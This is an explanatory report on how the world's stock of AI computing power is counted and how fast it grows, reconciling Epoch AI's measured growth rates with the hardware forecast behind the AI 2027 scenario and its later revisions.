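# Why growth in AI computing power and forecasts of the future stock disagree, and how to reconcile them

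## What is the stock of AI compute, and how is it counted?

The stock of AI compute is the combined computing power of all AI chips that exist at a given date, excluding those their owners have retired. It has grown several-fold a year since 2022, but the best-known forecasts have assumed that growth would slow. The disagreement is partly about factories, money and electricity, but it also arises because people count the stock in several units and quote growth rates for two different quantities, often without saying which.

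An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for one kind of work. Running a neural network means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them side by side where an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million such chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that compiles data on AI, and most of the public measurements of the stock are its work.)

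Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it for users (inference). *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, with the rest split between better chips and longer training runs. For inference, Epoch AI estimated that the chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request carries. Forecasts of how large a training run can get, or how many AI systems can work at once, therefore have to start from the chips. The stock of compute is a rate, measured in operations per second, which developers can use for many things besides training, while training compute is the total number of operations that go into one model.

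### Stock, additions and growth

The stock of AI compute at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the year's additions, minus retirements. Additions are the computing power of the chips that designers sell or deliver in a period.

The growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. With a growth factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. A factor of 2.5 gives about nine months, 3.3 gives seven, and 2.25 gives a little over ten. Small differences in the growth factor compound, so over three years a quantity multiplies by 36 at 3.3x a year and by 11 at 2.25x.

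Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the measurements, does not subtract retired chips. Its stock is a running total of shipments since 2022 for Nvidia, with later starting dates for the other designers. This omission hardly matters while growth is fast. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, put a chip's typical life at three to six years. If additions have long grown 2.5x a year, chips more than four years old make up only about 2.6% of everything ever shipped, compared with 41% if additions have long grown 1.25x a year. A forecaster who extrapolates from the last few years can therefore mostly ignore retirement, but one who expects a sharp and lasting slowdown has to account for it.

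Some shipped chips may also not be running yet. Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, but these may still be waiting for a building or a power connection. Other chips sit in inventory before delivery. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in inventory at the start of 2026.

### H100-equivalents and the precision problem

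Counting chips is a misleading way to measure computing power, since a recent chip does the work of several older ones. People also differ on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but You and colleagues worked out that he was counting the two dies (slabs of silicon) in each package separately. By the usual count, Nvidia had shipped 3 million.

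The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's specified peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. ("Dense" means the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.) By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e, a million of Amazon's Trainium2 about 0.66 million, and a million of Google's old TPU v3 only 62,000.

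Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the chip's speed. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits, so a total in operations per second is ambiguous by a factor of two unless its author gives the precision.

Counting in H100e mostly removes the ambiguity about precision, because moving from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles the performance of both the H100 and the chip compared with it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converts chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit width. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either precision (roughly 1,000 times 16, or 2,000 times 8). Dean's unit and Epoch's are therefore nearly interchangeable for most chips, though Dean leaves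 out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance.

The choice of precision affects the count when a chip gains more or less than the H100 does from lower precision. Huawei's Ascend 910C could be such a chip. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for it, so You et al. assume that it runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. On that assumption, the roughly 600,000 chips they attribute to 2025 come to 460,000 H100e. If the 910C actually gained nothing at 8 bits, the 8-bit count would halve, while a 16-bit count would not change. An 8-bit unit also leaves out any extra speed newer chips have at 4 bits, a format that developers already use.

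H100e is still an imprecise measure. Designers rarely disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates most designers' sales from revenue and estimated prices. The top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. Estimates of computing power depend as much on the mix of chip models as on the number of chips. When You and colleagues revised their assumptions about Google's production in January 2026, their estimate of TPU units rose by about 5%, while their estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%.

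### Counting by memory

Memory bandwidth can also limit a chip's performance. This is the amount of data per second that the chip can move to and from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. To produce each new token, a chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does so. For that work, memory bandwidth may be a better measure than peak arithmetic.

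The two measures rank chips differently. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so it counts as about one H100e, but it has 76% more memory. Trainium2 has two thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed and a similar amount of memory. The chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second. Epoch AI finds that this total has grown 4.1x a year, well above the usual figure for arithmetic.

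A newer index is meant to combine arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models through long tasks of many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. According to a Russian press account of the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the index models requests that each have 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and add about 1,000 more. On that workload, one Nvidia GB300 chip equals eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic.

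So the same shipments over the same year yield growth of 2.6x or 4.6x, depending on the workload. The higher figure comes from a model of the hardware, but in a test, a GB300 running Kimi K3 reached only about half the throughput that the index implied. H100e remains the more usable unit for training and for comparison with older forecasts, though it probably understates recent growth in the number of AI agents the world could run.

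### Gigawatts

The stock of AI compute can also be measured in units of electrical power. Grid and data centre planners need power figures anyway, and it is often easier to establish a building's power supply than what equipment it contains.

A figure in gigawatts can refer to chip power, IT power or facility power. Chip power is the sum of the chips' rated maximum draw. IT power adds the rest of the servers and the network between them. Facility power adds cooling and the losses in delivering electricity, and Epoch AI puts it at roughly twice chip power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a stock of more than 15 million H100e, and the chips alone would draw over 10 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, gives about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026. Doubling the first figure to estimate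 facility power closes about half the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in scope and date.

Gigawatts also grow more slowly than H100e, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. If additions grow by a factor *g* in H100e and the efficiency of new chips improves by a factor *e*, additions grow by *g*/*e* in gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates of *e* differ. It describes leading chips as becoming roughly 40% more efficient each year, which is a doubling every 2.1 years, but also as doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. Its comparison of Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024) gives a threefold gain in four years, or 32% a year. With additions growing 2.5x in H100e, these values imply growth of between 1.8x and 1.9x in gigawatts.

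Data on actual sites also show computing power growing faster than power capacity. The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time of the record for power capacity at ten months. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year. Forecasts show the same gap. In Dean's projection, the stock grows 25-fold between 2023 and 2027 in H100e but about 12-fold in gigawatts. Anyone who compared a forecast in gigawatts with past growth in H100e would therefore see a slowdown that nobody had predicted.

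The choice of unit can change estimates of a country's share of the world's stock as well as estimates of growth. In a note to its forecast, Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 5% in H100e and 11.5% in gigawatts, and attributes the difference to Chinese hardware being less power-efficient. The two shares imply that an H100e of computing power in China draws about two and a half times as much electricity as one elsewhere.

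The 5% figure may be too low, even apart from the question of units. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Its median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, which it estimates would be roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, which is closer to 10% of the world's stock than to 5%.

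### Why a stock can slow when additions do not

Even when measured in the same unit, the stock and the additions to it can grow at different rates for years. For example, the stock might start at 4, in any unit, while additions grow at a constant 2.5x a year and nothing is retired.

| Year | Additions | Growth of additions | Stock at year end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 4 | – |
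| 1 | 10 | – | 14 | 3.5x |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5x | 39 | 2.8x |
| 3 | 62.5 | 2.5x | 101.5 | 2.6x |

The stock's annual growth falls from 3.5x to 2.8x to 2.6x, even though additions keep growing at a steady 2.5x a year. In a fourth year the stock would grow 2.54x, and its growth would keep falling towards 2.5x without reaching it.

The cause is the size of the starting stock. A stock that began at 6.67 would grow exactly 2.5x from the first year, since adding 10 to 6.67 gives 16.67. A starting stock of 4 is small relative to the first year's additions, as happens after a surge in sales, so its growth starts above 2.5x and then slows. A starting stock of 10 grows 2x, then 2.25x, then 2.4x, accelerating even though sales growth stays the same. The real figures for 2025 resemble the table. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year while additions grew 2.7x. A forecaster can therefore predict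 slower growth of the stock without expecting sales growth to slow, and a growth rate fitted to sales is not a direct test of a forecast for the stock.

The stock of AI compute has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, according to an often-quoted figure in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Dean's April 2025 forecast had the stock growing only 2.25x a year through the end of 2027.

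## How fast has AI compute grown?

The 3.3x figure is the annual growth rate of the computing power added each quarter, though people usually quote it as growth of the stock. Epoch AI also introduces it as growth in the total computing capacity available, but calculated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e that designers sold in each quarter since 2022. The slope corresponds to 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. That interval reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line, but not the uncertainty in each quarter's estimate.

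Epoch AI also has an older series for the stock itself, which covers only Nvidia's chips and grew 2.3x a year from 2019. The two series differ in what they measure, which chips they cover and when they start. The starting date probably matters a lot, because the 3.3x series starts just before chip sales surged in 2023.

### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

The Nvidia estimate is the most important of Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates because the company accounts for more than 60% of the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's reported computing revenue, which excludes networking equipment. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in computing revenue for the fiscal year to January 2025, out of $115.3 billion for data centres as a whole. Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of this computing revenue came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

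Epoch next splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly based on remarks Nvidia's executives make on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. The prices are ranges because Nvidia does not publish them and sells some chips inside complete servers. Epoch uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200.

For example, Blackwell brought Nvidia about $11 billion in the three months to January 2025, its first large quarter of sales. At $37,000 a chip, that is roughly 297,000 chips. About two thirds of that fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so about 198,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024, close to the 201,000 in Epoch's table. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the total is roughly half a million H100e.

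Epoch uses a Monte Carlo simulation to put an interval around such an estimate. It repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a revenue share and a price at random from their ranges, then reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. For early 2025, the median is 521,000 B200s, with an interval of 444,000 to 609,000.

Estimating the number of Google's TPUs requires more guesswork. Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024 and has said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of such revenue. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. TPUs have no list price to divide this revenue by, so Epoch estimates the production cost of each chip from its processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds a gross margin of around 60% for Broadcom. A chip that costs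 $1,000 to make would then sell for $2,500. Epoch relies largely on conversations with industry experts to judge which TPU generation was in production in each quarter. The resulting intervals can be wide, and for the TPUv7 in the third quarter of 2025, the upper bound is more than three times the lower bound.

Epoch AI uses a revenue model for AMD similar to the one it uses for Nvidia, based on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of chip volume. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, it uses the annual report to estimate about 110,000 chips in 2025, each with a quarter of the computing power of an H100.

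Amazon's chip count has been the hardest to estimate. In January 2026, Epoch used the size of Amazon's data centres and analysts' reports to estimate that the company had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon said the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that figure.

The Nvidia estimates have held up better. Through October 2025 and excluding China, Epoch's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips, while Huang's statement implies 3 million. For Hopper chips, the model gives 4.3 million and Huang's figure is 4 million. Epoch has not resolved the discrepancy, but the model may assign too much revenue to Hopper or use Blackwell prices that are slightly too high.

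Errors of this kind affect the total more than the growth rate. If Epoch overestimated prices by 15% every year, its estimate of the stock would be too low but would grow at the same rate. An error distorts the growth rate when it changes over time, which would happen if Epoch assigned revenue to the wrong chip generation during a changeover.

### The surge of 2023 and what followed

Adding up the medians in Epoch's quarterly table gives annual figures. The table stops partway through the last quarter of 2025. For that quarter, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments by maker, which total about 4.5 million H100e.

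| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Running total (million H100e) | Growth of running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6x | 1.57 | 5.6x |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 4.1x | 6.88 | 4.4x |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 2.7x | 21.1 | 3.1x |

The 2025 row agrees with the growth rates cited earlier for that year from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch's own total for the end of 2025 is a little lower, at about 20 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from the Trainium2 chips, because the quarterly table predates Amazon's disclosure.

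Most of the 2023 surge came from one product, Nvidia's H100. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Over the same year, total additions per quarter rose from 91,000 H100e to 534,000, which is the roughly 6x growth Epoch AI reports for 2023. The annual totals in the table rose only 4.6x because much of the increase came late in the year. Since 2024, Epoch estimates that additions have grown about 2.5x a year. The 3.3x figure therefore averages a surge and a slower period, and does not describe either very well.

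Gaps in coverage also distort the growth factors for 2023 and 2024. Epoch's data begin in early 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. The running total starts from zero in 2022, so its early growth is too high. The entry of Amazon, AMD and Huawei into the table then raises additions in 2024. Epoch considers the effect on its growth rate minimal because it estimates that these makers accounted for under 10% of chip production in early 2024. But in its own table, they account for a quarter of the H100e sold in those months, and more than a fifth even after the cut to Trainium2.

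Additions from Nvidia and Google alone grew 3.1x in 2024 and 2.9x in 2025, so most of the apparent slowdown between those years disappears when the same makers are counted in both. Refitting Epoch's line to the complete quarters in the table gives growth of about 3.9x a year for all makers and about 3.5x for Nvidia and Google. Both figures are within the published interval, but the central estimate depends on which quarters and makers are included.

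Epoch AI's figures for every year leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi line, and chips from startups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Epoch AI thinks these together probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock. As of February 2026, it also left out Amazon's newest chip, the Trainium3, because it lacked evidence about volumes. Consumer graphics cards are outside its scope.

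Epoch AI estimates that if chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. With a delay of two quarters, the figure falls to 12 million. A constant delay shifts the curve later without changing its shape, so it has little effect on the long-run growth rate. If the delay lengthened, for instance because of a shortage of power connections, the operating stock would grow more slowly than cumulative sales.

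### More money and cheaper computing

Additions grow when buyers spend more and when a dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing the 2.5x annual growth in additions by 1.49 implies that spending on chips has grown about 1.7x a year. This fits Epoch's estimate that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

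Spending has grown fairly steadily since the surge, but performance per dollar has improved in spurts. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Elsewhere, Epoch has used a longer-run improvement in performance per dollar of about 30% a year. At that rate, the same growth in spending would yield additions growing only 2.2x, so a large part of the recent pace depends on one generation of chips that happened to be a big improvement.

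### Training runs, supercomputers and single companies

Several narrower series grow at other rates, and people often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Among the five largest models at any time, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips times the speed each one achieves times the length of the run. Because these factors multiply, their percentage shares of growth apply to logarithms. The estimate cited earlier, that about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, therefore means roughly 1.9x a year from that source. That leaves about 2.6x a year for better chips and longer runs together, or about 1.6x each if they contributed equally.

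Longer runs explain part of the gap between the 5x growth in training compute and the 2.5x growth in additions, since the length of a run doesn't affect the stock of chips. Training compute can also grow faster than the stock because a single run uses so little of it. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform that many in about seven hours, running at full rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A developer can increase its largest run much faster than the world increases its stock, as long as it can find the money and connect the chips. The 5x trend has become harder to check, though, because developers of closed models have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

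The computing power of leading AI supercomputers (large clusters of chips) has grown about 2.5x a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Few systems had more than 10,000 chips in 2019, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 by the time of the study. Each year, the cost of the leading systems rose 1.9x and their power demand doubled.

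This rate matches Epoch's 2.5x for additions since 2024 only by coincidence. The supercomputer series counts 16-bit operations, covers an earlier period, follows only the largest machines, and draws on a dataset with 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The largest sites have grown faster since then. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 1.5 million by November 2026. Owners were putting more of their chips in one place, which makes the largest site bigger without adding to the total stock.

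OpenAI has the best-documented growth of any developer, because it has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into H100e and estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about 4x a year. Power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, a factor of 9.5, mostly because OpenAI used more chips. Computing power per watt rose by the remaining factor of 1.8.

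OpenAI's growing share of the world's chips explains only a small part of its pace. Over the same two years, the world's stock grew about 13-fold by the running totals above, or 11-fold counting only Nvidia and Google, so OpenAI's share rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.5. Most of that gain came in 2025, when OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x while the stock tripled. In 2024, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7x, roughly in line with the world's stock.

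Other developers have been catching up. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI (by then SpaceXAI). These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind could well have had more than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has lately been growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the extra money bought no extra computing power, however, because rental prices for AI chips had risen by around 30% by May 2026.

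A company cannot outgrow the world's stock of AI compute indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it assumes hold 20% of the stock between them. If their compute quadrupled every year while the stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as everyone else. One company's growth of 4x a year is therefore poor evidence that the stock can grow that fast.

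### Is growth still slowing?

Additions are clearly growing more slowly now than in 2023, but it is much less certain whether their growth has slowed further since 2024. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, who published the 2.5x estimate in late October 2026, found some signs of a further slowdown within the period, but these were not statistically significant.

A slowdown would be hard to detect in the quarterly figures. At a steady 2.5x a year, additions would rise by about 26% every quarter. In Epoch's table, they rose by about 21% in each of the middle quarters of 2024, by 40% and 43% in the two quarters when Blackwell arrived, and by 12% and 28% in the next two. If the annual rate fell from 2.7x to 2.3x, the typical quarterly rise would only fall from 28% to 23%. With swings this large, ten or so quarters of data could easily hide such a change or create the appearance of one.

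There is also some evidence against a sharp slowdown. Additions grew about 4.9-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, or about 2.5x a year. Epoch's later estimate, which includes part of 2026, is also 2.5x a year. If growth had fallen steeply in 2026, the estimate should have dropped, though data revisions could be hiding a small decline.

Epoch AI suggests that any recent weakness may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Until a new generation sells in volume, additions can grow only if companies buy more of the old chips. Once it does, each new chip adds considerably more computing power.

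Google's TPU shipments followed a similar pattern in 2026. They were about 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and about 1 million in the second quarter of 2026. They then doubled to 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, as the number of chips rose by about 65% and production shifted to more powerful models. Anyone who had fitted a trend to the data through June would have concluded that shipments had stalled, but third-quarter shipments were 2.5 times those of a year earlier.

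Google's share of the market is too small for this to show that the total will recover in the same way, and Nvidia's figures for Rubin could still fall short of expectations. But the stock should grow more slowly even if additions keep growing at the same rate, as in the earlier worked example. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, they will come to about 35 million H100e and bring the stock to around 55 million. The stock would grow about 2.7x that year, compared with roughly 3x in 2025.

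## What did the published forecasts say, and how were they built?

Dean's forecast is a supply-side model, which adds up estimates of how much computing power the chip industry can make each year. A trend extrapolation instead continues a growth rate fitted to past data. Dean wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, so the group needed to estimate how many chips would be available to run them. Dean considers the sections on chip production and ownership fairly independent of the scenario, but the section on how a leading company would use its chips depends on it much more.

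### Two growth rates, multiplied

Dean splits the growth of production into two factors. He expects computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35x a year, and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65x a year. The product is 2.23x, which he rounds to 2.25x. In his forecast, the stock then grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
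|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Production (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third, apart from rounding. For instance, 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, with 2.4 times the H100's computing power per unit of area, come to 60 million H100e.

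The headline figures don't quite match. Growth of 2.25x a year over the 2.75 years from March 2025 to December 2027 would multiply the stock by 9.3, bringing it to 93 million H100e rather than 100 million. A tenfold rise in that time needs growth of 2.31x a year. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the table lists 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, and three years of growth at 2.25x would bring that to 97 million.

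The two factors describe production, but Dean also applies their product, 2.25x a year, to the stock. With 11 million added in 2025, production and stock can both grow at that rate only if the starting stock is 8.8 million (11 divided by 1.25). Dean starts from 8.5 million, so the shortcut causes little error from 2025 on.

The early stock figures are less well supported. He assumes, without deriving the number, that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023, and these make up half of his stock at the end of 2023. He also puts production in 2023 at 2 million, which he gets by dividing Nvidia's estimated shipments of 1.2 million H100e by its estimated market share of about 60%. Because the assumed older chips make up so much of the base, the stock grows only 2.1x in 2024 while production grows 2.5x.

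The starting stock hardly affects Dean's figure for the end of 2027, because he assumes that chips last roughly four years. Production from 2024 to 2027 adds up to 101 million H100e, almost exactly his final stock, and 2027 alone accounts for 60 million of that. An error of a fifth in his production figure for 2027 would change the final stock by 12 million, while the same error for 2024 would change it by 1 million.

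Dean forecasts that the stock will grow 2.1x in 2025, 2.2x in 2026 and 2.5x in 2027. These rates are all well below the 3.3x trend, but they rise each year. He expects production to slow only after 2027.

### Where the 1.35x comes from

Dean took the 1.35x for chip efficiency from the trend in Epoch AI's historical data and checked it against Nvidia's products. A new chip can be faster because it gets more computing power out of each square millimetre or because it is bigger. He counts only the first as efficiency and treats extra area as production, to avoid counting it twice.

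For the check, he compared the H100 with Rubin, the Nvidia chip he expected to be in wide use three years later. He projected that Rubin would perform 6×10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, six times as many as the H100, with about 2.4 times the area. Performance per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5x over three years, or 1.36x a year, which matches the trend.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Rubin figure was a projection. Dean started from the B200, at 2.5×10^15 operations a second, and multiplied by 1.2 for a larger chip, 1.7 for a finer manufacturing process and 1.1 for other improvements. The 1.1 was his judgement. The equivalent gain from the H100 to the B200 was 1.25x, but he thought a change of process would leave less room for such improvements. The three factors multiply to 2.24, but his Rubin figure is 2.4 times the B200's. The slip has little effect,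 since using 2.24 lowers the annual gain in efficiency from 1.36x to 1.33x. Nvidia gave more concrete details of Rubin at its GTC 2025 conference, but Dean had not yet included them when he published.

The scenario's story affects the production figures only in 2027. At 1.35x a year, efficiency would reach 2.2 times the H100's that year. Dean uses 2.4 because he expects AI systems to help design chips and companies to produce a wave of chips specialised for inference. The higher figure adds about 5 million H100e to the year's production, so a reader who rejects the scenario's account of 2027 can subtract 5 million from the final stock and keep the rest.

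### Where the 1.65x comes from

Factories print many AI chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The manufacturer then joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. Dean estimates how fast the supply of wafers, packaging and memory can each grow, and assumes chip production will grow only as fast as the slowest of the three. He relies mostly on figures for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, which he says hold about 90% and 60% of their markets, and expects their competitors to follow similar trends.

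Packaging and memory are the bottlenecks in this model, and he estimates their growth by combining company guidance with judgement. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix projected 1.6x growth in demand. He raises both rates to 2x, then lowers them to 1.65x to account for manufacturing difficulty.

Wafers are different because AI chips used so few of them. Dean estimates that TSMC's two most advanced production lines made about 2.5 million wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips, and that AI took at most 3% of that capacity. AI chip production could therefore grow many times over by displacing other products, even if factories hardly grew. AI 2027's *Research* page projects that wafer output will grow 1.1x a year and AI's share of it 1.5x, so the number of wafers used for AI will grow 1.65x. It projects that packaging and memory output will grow 1.6x a year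 with no gain in AI's share, since AI already uses most of the packaging capacity.

AI's share of wafers can't rise forever, and Dean expects wafer supply to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. His numbers don't imply a slowdown that soon. The 25 million H100-sized chips of 2027 would use 36% of TSMC's 2023 capacity on those lines, or about 20% of 2027 capacity if it expands 15% a year as he expects. If chip production kept growing 1.65x a year, AI's share would only reach around 60% in 2030. TSMC might refuse to turn away that much other business, but Dean doesn't argue this, so the 1.25x is best read as a judgement.

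The growth rate is also for chip area. If efficiency kept improving 1.35x a year, additions measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) would still grow about 1.7x a year after 2027.

### Power, money and the leading company

Dean forecasts power using another Epoch AI trend, in which chips' computing per watt grows 1.26x a year. Data-centre power per H100e falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 550 watts in 2027, so total power grows only about 1.9x a year.

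Spending doesn't limit production in Dean's model. He forecasts that annual spending on AI data centres will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, or about 1.5x a year, as the cost of owning an H100e falls from $40,000 to $15,000. He expects developers with tens of billions of dollars in revenue to sustain demand, but no step in his written argument reduces production if they don't. Readers who doubt that companies will spend $1 trillion in a year would have to lower the 2027 figure themselves.

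In the scenario, the leading company's compute grows faster than the world's stock. Dean models the company on OpenAI and expects its share of the world's AI compute to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027. That share would grow about 1.5x a year while the stock grows 2.25x, so the company's compute would grow about 3.4x a year. This is close to Epoch AI's 3.3x, which measures growth in worldwide sales rather than one company's projected compute.

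Training compute grows even faster. The scenario's early 2025 model takes 10^27 operations to train, and the model that finishes training in early 2027 takes 20 times as many. The world's stock of AI computing power grows less than fourfold between the two training periods. The company's rising share of that stock and a longer training run explain most of the difference, and Dean's rounding probably explains the rest.

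Dean labels the production section "uncertain but informed" and gives no range for the 100 million, so it is hard to say how far off the outcome would have to be to count against his forecast. His first full-year projection was 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million by then and that 16 million were running.

### The revisions

The later versions are in gigawatts and extend beyond 2027. According to Europe 2031, the spreadsheet behind the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast projected that global AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030.

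This figure is hard to reconcile with the written forecast. To go from 62 GW at the end of 2027 to 435 GW at the end of 2030, the total would have to grow 1.9x a year, as fast as it did before 2028. But Dean said growth in chip production would drop to about 1.25x a year. With his trends for efficiency and power, the capacity added each year would then grow about 1.34x a year. If it grew at that rate from the 33 GW added in 2027 in his table, the total would reach only about 245 GW by the end of 2030, before subtracting retired chips. The 435 GW figure therefore leaves out the slowdown described in the text, presumably because the spreadsheet used a different assumption for those years.

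The AI Futures Project later lowered the figure to 300 GW by 2030, about 30% below the original, according to a May 2026 draft of Europe 2031. The draft says the revised estimate would appear in a forthcoming scenario called AI 2030. The Europe 2031 team then extended the estimate by a year by fitting a logistic curve, which gave 373 GW in 2031. This S-shaped curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling.

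In the final version of the forecast, dated 11 June 2026, Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and colleagues no longer mention the 300 GW figure but still forecast about 370 GW worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. They describe growth slowing from 3.4x a year historically to around 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, and say that this agrees with the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work. They attribute the slowdown to supply bottlenecks, mainly in the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The 1.25x is the growth from 300 GW to 373 GW, so it comes from the logistic fit.

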